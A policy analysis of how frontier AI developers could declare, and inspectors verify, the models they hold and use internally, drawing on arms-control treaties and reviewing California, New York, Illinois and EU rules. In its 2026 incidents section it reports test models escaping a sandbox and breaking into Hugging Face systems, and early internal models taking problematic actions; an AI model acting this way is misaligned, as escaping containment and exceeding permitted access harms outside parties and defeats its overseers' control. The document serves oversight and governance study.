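# Verifying frontier AI developers' declarations of the models they hold and use internally

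## Background: internal models and the idea of a verified declaration

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also hold internal models, which they have not released to the public. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models within the company, for example to write code or run experiments. An inventory declaration is a developer's statement of which models it holds and how it deploys each one.

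*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally. Governments have made similar reports since the Cold War, declaring missiles, tanks, chemical weapons and nuclear material to one another or to international agencies under agreements that let the recipients check the declarations. Whether that practice can carry over to AI depends first on what kind of object a model is.

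### What a model consists of

Today's frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network processes a vast number of examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes this procedure as the foundation of general-purpose AI. The weights contain what the model has learned, so a developer that lost every copy of them would lose the model.

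The weights are stored as files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the files requires no manufacturing and leaves the original in place. The copy behaves exactly as the original does, and nothing in it shows which came first.

To use a model, someone has to load its weights from storage onto specialized chips and run software that feeds in text and collects the output. Developers usually add more software that lets the model browse the web, run programs or work through a long task by itself. Holding a model is therefore separate from deploying it, and a developer could truthfully state one while leaving out the other.

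A developer also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. Staff can return to any checkpoint to test it or to train it in a new direction. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data, produces a completely new checkpoint. According to the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023), this checkpoint may be gigabytes in size and has to be loaded separately from the original. Developers can also create a new model by distillation, in which they train a "student" on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A model made from another in any of these ways is called a derivative.

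One product name can thus cover several related files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards, in addition to the final model. Whether these count as one model or several depends on the counting rule.

### From training to internal use

Developers first pre-train a frontier model on a very large body of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model, reward it for good outputs and penalize it for bad ones, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specifications. They then combine it with other software and deploy it inside the company or to outside customers. In practice the stages overlap, and staff can use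 an early checkpoint while training continues.

Developers normally use a new model internally before releasing it, as appears to have happened with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Some models never leave the company, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) discusses both possibilities.

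The model that employees use may differ a good deal from the one that customers later get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal systems that have fewer safeguards and can read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a chatbot on a public website can do. The work these systems do matters outside the company because much of it goes into the next model. By the time Kwon and Casper wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's code, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated AI researcher".

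Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper reserve the term for systems available "exclusively within the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively", because a model that customers can also use may still be used for sensitive work inside the company. They count any model that performs what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition leaves out routine office use, so in that respect it is narrower than Kwon and Casper's. Under the exclusive definition, an inventory would stop listing a model as internal once customers began using it, even if its use inside the company had not changed.

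Outsiders see little of this. A released model generates information that its developer does not control, such as user reports, tests by independent researchers, press coverage and attention from competitors. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Regulators then have a circular problem, because they need information to conduct oversight and need oversight to compel the information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, describes internally deployed systems as among the least understood by AI researchers outside the companies. Developers do have legitimate reasons for withholding information. For example, news of a large pre-training run, months before any release, would be valuable to a competitor.

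### What came to light in 2026

Three disclosures in 2026 give a sense of how much about internal models can remain hidden from outsiders. The first concerns Mythos Preview, then the most capable model Anthropic had trained. Anthropic made an early version available for internal use on February 24 and published the system card 42 days later, on April 7. Maheshwari and colleagues describe this gap as at least six weeks. Anthropic was worried enough about the model that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Early internal versions nevertheless took a few actions that Anthropic calls problematic.

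During those weeks the public had no system card for the model, and the most capable model in Anthropic's latest Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did give Mythos Preview to external testers, including government organizations, and used their results in the system card. The company could therefore show an unreleased model to selected parties without the public knowing, and any confidential declaration scheme would rely on the same ability.

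The second disclosure followed a break-in. In July 2026, several models escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the intrusion, and it disclosed their involvement the next day. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". This research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling at the time. OpenAI had not intended the research model for public use, and only a small number of staff used it for research. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary accompanying the technical report, calls it Internal Model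 1 and describes it as one of multiple new research models that OpenAI had begun training in May and June with no plan to release them.

The clean-up after the intrusion suggests that an inventory can be incomplete without being dishonest. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down and its weights were locked away. On July 29, OpenAI identified one more checkpoint of the same family, with little traffic, and shut that down too. The company also had to stop work on derivative models and remove copies of the checkpoints from the places where researchers had kept them. OpenAI's account gives no sign of concealment. In an emergency, and with every reason to find all the relevant files, the company still needed almost another week to find the last one it reports. An inspectorate, the body that checks a declaration, would have to allow for both honest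 omissions and deliberate ones.

The incident also revived the legal question of whether the European Union's AI Act covers models that a company never releases. Andrš (2026) addressed this question that September in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI held unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies, including debates about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

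Public evidence supports part of this. Mills notes that a research version of Claude that Anthropic had not released proved the Riemann hypothesis, with one of the company's mathematicians presenting the proof, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of mathematical results. Claims about how many such models exist, and how far ahead of the public ones they are, rest on statements by unnamed employees. Developers now publish disclosures when they release a model, which is already late. If they began keeping their best models permanently internal, those models would no longer get even these disclosures.

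### Declaring and checking

Arms control has a procedure for when one party holds things that another cannot see. The declarer, a state or a company, says what it holds, and an inspectorate compares the statement with what it can observe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls its version safeguards, and concedes in its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) that "absolute assurance" is not possible. It aims for credible assurance, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from cheating. Credible assurance is a more modest standard than proof, but it is more useful to hold a developer to.

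A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a traveler declares two bottles of whisky on a customs form, and an officer finds two in her suitcase. The declaration is correct, because everything on it is as stated, but it is complete only if she has no other bottles. The officer can check correctness by starting from the items on the form, but the form doesn't show where an undeclared bottle might be. Finding none in her coat doesn't rule out one in her other bag.

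Completeness is harder to establish than correctness, and inspectorates have not always tried to establish it. Until 1991, the IAEA tacitly assumed that a state's first report was complete. A declaration of AI models could also be correct but incomplete. For example, a list of the OpenAI family drawn up on July 23 could have described every listed model accurately but omitted the late checkpoint.

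For files of weights, hashes make part of the check for correctness easy. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it represents the file and depends on the file's entire contents, and changing a single bit produces a completely different value. The file cannot be reconstructed from its hash, so a developer could give an inspectorate the hashes of all its checkpoints without revealing the models themselves. If an inspector later computes the hash of a file on the developer's servers and gets the declared value, the file is, for practical purposes, certain to be the declared one.

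A matching hash does not reveal what the model can do or who is using it, and a file the developer left off the list has no declared hash to match. Hashes are also inconveniently sensitive, because one more training step changes the hash entirely, even when the model's behavior has hardly changed.

Most of the practical experience with declarations comes from six regimes:

- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.
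- The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers.
- New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set lower limits on strategic warheads and on the missiles and bombers that carry them.
- The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 capped tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to declare and destroy the stocks they have.
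- Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material and facilities to making weapons.

All six deal with heavy objects or with substances that someone can weigh and sample. A missile needs a factory, a transporter and a crew, and satellites may detect it when it moves. A model's weights are data that can be stored on a disk. However, training and running a frontier model takes a large number of chips, which are physical objects too.

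The parties who might want a declaration also want different things from it. A regulator may need to know whether a developer is obeying the law. A rival company or foreign government considering restraint of its own would need confidence that the developer has no stronger, undeclared model in another data center. The public will never see the files, so it has to trust whoever did. What would make a developer's inventory declaration credible, and to whom?

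## What developers must already disclose about internal models

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that may require frontier developers to tell a government something about their internal models. Legislators wrote these laws to make companies assess and manage serious risks, not to create an inventory of models. How close each law comes to requiring an inventory depends on which models trigger it, whether a model that never leaves the company counts, who receives the information, and whether anyone checks it.

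### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of its wording, and both take effect on January 1, 2027.

The three laws share their thresholds. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of SB 53 in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That many operations would take about a month on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total includes the original training run and fine-tuning, so the total for a derivative made by further training includes the operations that went into its parent. It is less clear how the threshold applies to distillation, because a student model may need far fewer than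 10²⁶ operations of its own and the law does not specify whether the teacher's operations count.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A well-funded company that sells nothing could therefore train a frontier model for its own use without having to report regularly on it to California. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

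The laws require a developer to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report includes the model's release date, its intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of risk assessments. Because the laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, a developer does not have to publish a report for a purely internal model.

A separate duty covers internal models. Every three months, a large developer must summarize for the state "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without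 meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The developer summarizes whatever assessments it has made. The wording does not require it to assess each model separately, name or count its internal models, or describe what staff do with them. One summary covering all internal models as a group would apparently be enough. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

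Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover how the company decides to use a model "extensively internally" and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The public therefore learns the company's procedures for internal models but not which models they apply to.

The quarterly summaries are confidential. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public records requests. In Illinois they go to the state's emergency management agency. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to receive them, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, allows that office to pass them to other government bodies. California's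 law lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports in a similar way, but that provision does not mention the summaries. None of the three laws gives rival developers or foreign governments access to the summaries.

New York and Illinois also require something that looks more like a declaration, a disclosure statement that a large developer must file before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. This covers purely internal models, because developing one is enough to trigger the requirement. But the statement lists the company's names, offices, principal owners and contacts, not its models. A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

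New York could change this without new legislation. By law, the statement must contain all the information the office requires, and a separate section allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A regulation requiring a list of internal models would seem to fit that wording, although a developer might challenge it in court.

### False statements, fines and audits

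All three laws prohibit a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also liable for false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This exemption would probably protect a company that overlooked a checkpoint, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

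The prohibition is narrow. If a developer told California that it had three internal models when it had five, it would break this rule only if the false number misled the state about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A developer that gave no number would be even less likely to break the rule. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

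SB 53 does not provide for audits or inspections, so the Office of Emergency Services has to rely largely on what developers send it, though it may also hear from insiders. The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general or a federal authority. An employee who knew of an unreported model could use this route if the model posed such a danger. Failing to report the model would not in itself be a violation, because the law does not require developers to list their models.

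From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's legal definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that the law covers a given model.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to the act by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the act on July 6, 2026. The audits and the duty to publish a framework do not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

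The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, requires a large developer to hire, each year, an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

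The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor would find it hard to confirm that a framework applies to all of a company's frontier models without asking what those models are, so a careful auditor may well request a list. But the law doesn't require the auditor to establish that the list is complete, and a company could argue that searching its servers goes beyond what is reasonably necessary.

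### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 52, the company providing such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the company learns that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date.

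Of the requirements in the four laws, this is the closest to a register of models. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission may therefore learn of a model while it is still internal, if the company intends to sell it in the EU.

Providers can show that they meet their obligations by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. As Maheshwari and colleagues point out, the Code counts a developer's own use of a model as "use" and lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk that signatories must assess. Signatories must tell the Commission's AI Office how they have used a model and how they expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. For the models it covers, the Code requires more information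 about internal deployment than the American laws do.

The Commission also has stronger means of checking. Under the Act, it can demand documents and information from providers and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It gained these enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. On August 29, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information.

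Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese article on how the law treats unreleased models, reports that the Commission's requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published a full list of recipients. The first request focuses on systemic risk, following the summer's incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3 percent would be €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California.

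The Act penalizes incomplete replies, so if the AI Office asked a provider to list its models with systemic risk, leaving one out could itself be an offense. Whether the list would have to include internal models depends on whether the Act covers them.

### Whether the Act covers models that nobody sells

The argument that the EU AI Act does not cover purely internal models starts from its definitions. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. It defines a provider as someone who places such a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Huxiu concludes that the OpenAI research model with the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face intrusion falls outside these definitions, since OpenAI never intended to release it. The article treats this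 as a flaw in the Act, which it says was written with finished products in mind, but accepts that there is substantial room for other interpretations.

Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, argues in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act can apply to AI that a company uses only internally, though it concedes that the question remains open. The argument relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a model combined with the software that makes it usable. A company can bring a system within the Act by "putting it into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. The Act also covers companies in the EU that use AI systems, and companies elsewhere whose systems produce output that someone uses in the EU. A developer in San Francisco could therefore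 fall under the Act if its staff in Dublin worked with the internal system or its results.

That covers the system, but the notification duty applies to the model. Apollo Research connects the two through Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. Staff can do little with model weights alone, so nearly every internal model in practical use would qualify.

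The recital also exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose internal models write much of the code for its next product would struggle to call them inessential. The exemption seems more plausible for a model that a few researchers use for experiments. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create obligations of their own, so an argument that depends on one can be challenged.

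Two further exemptions narrow the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research reads this exemption as ending when internal deployment begins, whereas a developer would say that an unreleased model is still in development. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The Act does not define that phrase, so Apollo Research borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small experiments under controlled conditions and work aimed at a product. A model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would probably qualify, but one that helps to build a commercial successor would not.

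Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. The broader reading seems stronger for models that employees across a company use every day as coding or research agents than for experimental models still being tested. The Hugging Face research model was experimental, so even a ruling for the broader reading might leave out some of the models that regulators most want to know about.

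### A voluntary accord and a revoked order

The United States has no federal law of this kind. It does have a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

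- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

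The accord appears to include internal models, since its controls apply during training. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers involves telling a government or the public which models exist. An auditor could confirm that the controls were sound on every model it saw without knowing whether it had seen all of them. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

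An earlier federal measure came closer to requiring an inventory. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models". The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations used in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training, the results of safety tests, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how those weights were protected.

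An inventory declaration records which models a developer holds and which it uses internally. The order required companies to report the models they held, with no exception for internal ones. It also required them to report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters, which would have given the government some idea of how much training each company could do.

The order barely addressed how companies deployed their models internally, and its reporting provisions did not assign any inspection body to look for undeclared models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

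### Proposals for fuller reporting

The state laws leave developers to decide what goes into an internal-use summary, so Maheshwari and colleagues wrote an April 2026 guide to what it should contain. They propose that developers generally report only on their most capable or highest-risk internal model. A model would be in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the company has released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a new method that makes misaligned goals harder to rule out.

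The developer then checks whether its previous safety case, a structured argument that internal use is acceptably safe, still holds. If the new model has undermined it, the developer submits an update within 14 days. Otherwise it sends a short report every quarter, partly because many small changes can add up to a much riskier system. If the developer uses several similar models, it can report on only the riskiest and explain why the argument also applies to the others.

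This is a sensible way to limit paperwork, since internal variants may be numerous and short-lived, and a safety regulator most needs to understand the riskiest model. But it assumes that the regulator can trust the company's choice, because an inspectorate can't confirm that a model is the company's most capable without knowing about the others. The guide asks developers to explain any evidence they leave out, because otherwise nobody could tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment, and the same reasoning applies to any models they leave out.

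Charnock and colleagues would have developers answer questions about what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and how the company governs them. Some of the answers would be useful in an inventory declaration, such as whether an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of a public one, what share of internal computing it uses, what kinds of tasks it does, and roughly how many employees have access. Developers would report after any significant change and at least every 90 days, giving the public a summary and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

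They also considered asking for the total number of internal deployments and how long each had been running, but gave these lower priority than questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That ranking is reasonable for assessing risk, because one poorly supervised agent may matter more than 20 harmless ones. But the total is important for verifying a declaration, because without it a reader cannot tell whether the answers describe all the company's internal deployments or only those that reflect well on it.

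Their discussion of costs suggests that the information would not be hard to add. They expect much of the expense to come at the start, when a company would have to build and reconcile an inventory of its internal models to answer the questions. Once the company had that inventory, a regulator could ask for it. They acknowledge that the reports would be difficult to verify without access to the models and the surrounding infrastructure, and point to a recent exercise in which four developers gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models.

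A model registry would mainly require developers to list their models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, 2024) proposed national registries of frontier models that would record details such as a model's architecture, its size, and the computation and data used to train it. A registry could include internal models from the start if developers had to register them at training, but it would miss them, as transparency reports do, if registration were required only at release. It would also need entries for internal deployments, because the same weights may serve as a research assistant one month and run experiments unsupervised the next.

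The most recent proposal is an October 2026 framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. It would require companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Such a report would cover perhaps the most important internal use, but it would not list the models a company holds. In Congress, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

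### Whether any rule requires a full inventory

As of early December 2026, none of these rules requires a developer to declare all its internal models and how it uses each one. SB 53 is in force, but it requires summaries of risk rather than a list of models. The AI Act requires notification model by model, though possibly only for models that reach the market. The New York and Illinois laws will not change this when they take effect in January, unless New York's new office uses its power to ask for more.

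| Rule or proposal | Are purely internal models covered? | Who receives the information | Outside check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, in risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | None in the law | Names, number and uses of models |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, in risk summaries | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None in the law | The same, unless the office adds them |
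| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Yes, in risk summaries | Emergency management agency | Annual audit from 2028 | A list of models for the auditor to check |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | European Commission | Information requests and evaluations | Models solely for scientific research, and possibly all unreleased models |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Subject to the same dispute | AI Office | The Commission's powers under the Act | Companies that have not signed |
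| White House accord (voluntary) | Apparently | The company's board | External auditor of controls | Any report to government or the public |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes | Federal government | None in the reporting provisions | How companies deployed each model |
| Maheshwari and colleagues (proposal) | Yes, mainly the riskiest | Regulators, with public summaries | None built in | Less risky internal models |
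| Charnock and colleagues (proposal) | Yes, if used for privileged tasks | Regulators, evaluators and the public | None built in | Number of deployments, and models not in use |
| Model registries (proposal) | Depends on when registration falls due | Government | Depends on the design | Internal deployments, unless entries record them |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (proposal) | Yes, when used to develop AI | Federal government | Not specified in the news summary | Apparently, models with other uses or none |

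## What counts as one model and one deployment

A law that required a full inventory would have to define what counts as one entry. A developer asked how many models it held could truthfully give several answers, depending on whether it counted products, sets of weights or copies of files. Arms control negotiators had the same difficulty with weapons, so each treaty needed a unit of account (the thing that a declaration counts) and rules for counting it.

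### How treaties chose their units

Nuclear warheads were the main danger that START addressed, but they are hard to count. A warhead sits under a missile's nose cone, hidden from satellites, and its owner does not want foreign inspectors to examine it closely. The negotiators therefore agreed to count missiles and multiply by a fixed number of warheads for each type. Under the US State Department's text of the *START Treaty*, an accompanying memorandum listed that number for each existing type. Fifty missiles of a type rated at ten warheads counted as 500 warheads, even if the owner had put only six on each missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation links the treaty's counting rules to the technical difficulty of verification.

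For a new type of missile, the number was generally the most reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) that the owner had flight-tested on it. To prevent evasion, the treaty also counted simulated releases, so a missile that released six vehicles in a test and then went through the motions of releasing six more counted as having twelve.

The treaty also defined when a weapon began to count. A missile counted once it first left the factory, and a silo counted once the builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after they started digging, whichever came first. The 12-month limit meant that a country could not keep a silo out of the count by leaving it unfinished.

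The *New START Treaty* counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, which was more accurate but required closer inspection. Its rule for bombers was less accurate than START's. START had counted an American bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, up to a set number of aircraft. New START counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so counting loaded weapons would have given a total near zero. Inspectors could, however, easily count the aircraft at an air base.

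This rule could undercount the warheads that bombers were able to carry. Fifty bombers that could carry ten warheads each added 50 to the total instead of 500. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, a critique of the treaty, argued that New START would not necessarily reduce the number of operationally deployed warheads.

New START also separated deployed weapons from the rest. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Without the second limit, a country could have kept a large reserve of empty launchers and loaded them in a crisis.

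The Chemical Weapons Convention needed a different approach because the same chemical can be a weapon or an industrial ingredient, so it defines a weapon by its purpose. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the convention's inspectorate, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Laboratory tests cannot show what a sample is for, so routine verification relies heavily on three lists of named chemicals, called schedules.

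The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the schedules stayed the same from 1997 to June 2020, despite published accusations that Soviet scientists had investigated agents more toxic than any listed. In March 2018, an attacker used one of these agents, A-234, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A-234 was not on the schedules, but it was still a chemical weapon under the general definition, so Britain could accuse Russia of failing for years to declare its chemical weapons programs. Russia denied the accusation.

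The convention's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the schedules. Four new entries took effect on June 7, 2020, and Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) reports that states now have to declare A-234. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW (2020) found that his blood and urine contained traces of a chemical that was structurally similar to the newly listed agents but was not on the list.

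Within three months, the updated list was therefore missing an agent. Kelle concludes that lists are an inherently limited way to implement a general prohibition. The general definition covered both poisons, but by itself it gives inspectors little to measure.

These treaties suggest that a good unit is one an inspector can check, even if it does not match the danger exactly. Parties can allow for a unit that is wrong by a known amount, as with New START's bombers. If nobody can check the unit, the parties will argue about whether the numbers are true. They also need a broader definition to cover whatever the unit misses, and a way to revise the rules. New START, for example, let either side bring questions about a new kind of weapon to a joint commission.

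### Counting the results of one training run

Suppose a developer completes one large training run, which leaves 200 checkpoints. Staff train 12 variants from the last checkpoint, perhaps including one for coding and one without safeguards. They then distill 3 smaller models from one of the variants. This makes 15 finished models, and the developer keeps each of them in 5 data centers. There are at least five ways to count the results:

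- A training run is one effort to train a model from scratch. The developer has completed 1, or 16 if each round of further training or distillation counts as a run.
- Distinct sets of weights number 215, made up of the 200 checkpoints, the 12 variants and the 3 distilled models.
- Derivatives number 15, because all the finished models descend from the last checkpoint.
- A system is a set of weights together with the tools, instructions and safeguards around it. If staff run each finished model in 4 different setups, there are 60.
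- A stored copy is one complete set of a model's files in one place. There are 75 copies of the finished models, and at least 200 more if the developer has kept every checkpoint.

The developer could therefore truthfully declare 15, 215 or 75 models, depending on the definition. A developer that declared 15 under one definition might hold far more models than one that declared 75 under another.

Training runs are the easiest of these units to connect to something physical, since a large run occupies many chips for weeks. But declaring only the run would leave out the differences among everything made from it. Sets of weights are the most exact unit because a hash identifies each one, but their number depends on trivial choices, such as how many checkpoints to keep. If the developer had also kept 10 checkpoints from training each of the 12 variants, the count would be 335 instead of 215, but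 the developer would have no important new ability.

Counting systems, meaning models together with their tools, permissions and instructions, comes closest to capturing what makes a model dangerous, because tools and permissions determine what it can do. But a system changes whenever someone edits an instruction. Counting stored copies matters for preventing theft, but routine backups would inflate the total.

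The finished set of weights seems the best main unit. An inspector can check it against a hash, and there are few enough to examine individually. Each entry would name the training run and the model or models it came from. For the remaining checkpoints, the developer could supply only hashes. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for all 215 sets of weights would take up less than 7 kilobytes.

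Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* includes a similar requirement among the rules rival governments might agree on. Developers would give at least one independent body cryptographic commitments, such as hashes, to all their checkpoints and to the software around the models.

"Finished" also needs a definition, or a developer could keep a model off the list by saying it was still in training. Under a rule modeled on START's rule for silos, a set of weights could count as finished when someone first uses it for anything other than measuring training progress, or an agreed number of days after the run began, whichever comes first. The checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked after the Hugging Face intrusion might well have needed its own entry under this rule, since it was still receiving some traffic.

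### Grouping models into families

Even a list of finished models could become long. In their registry proposal, McKernon and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 was originally a family of eight models, spanning three orders of magnitude in size, and that the name could later have referred to at least fifty. They propose that developers register models in families, much as the US Food and Drug Administration lets a company register a drug once for several dose strengths.

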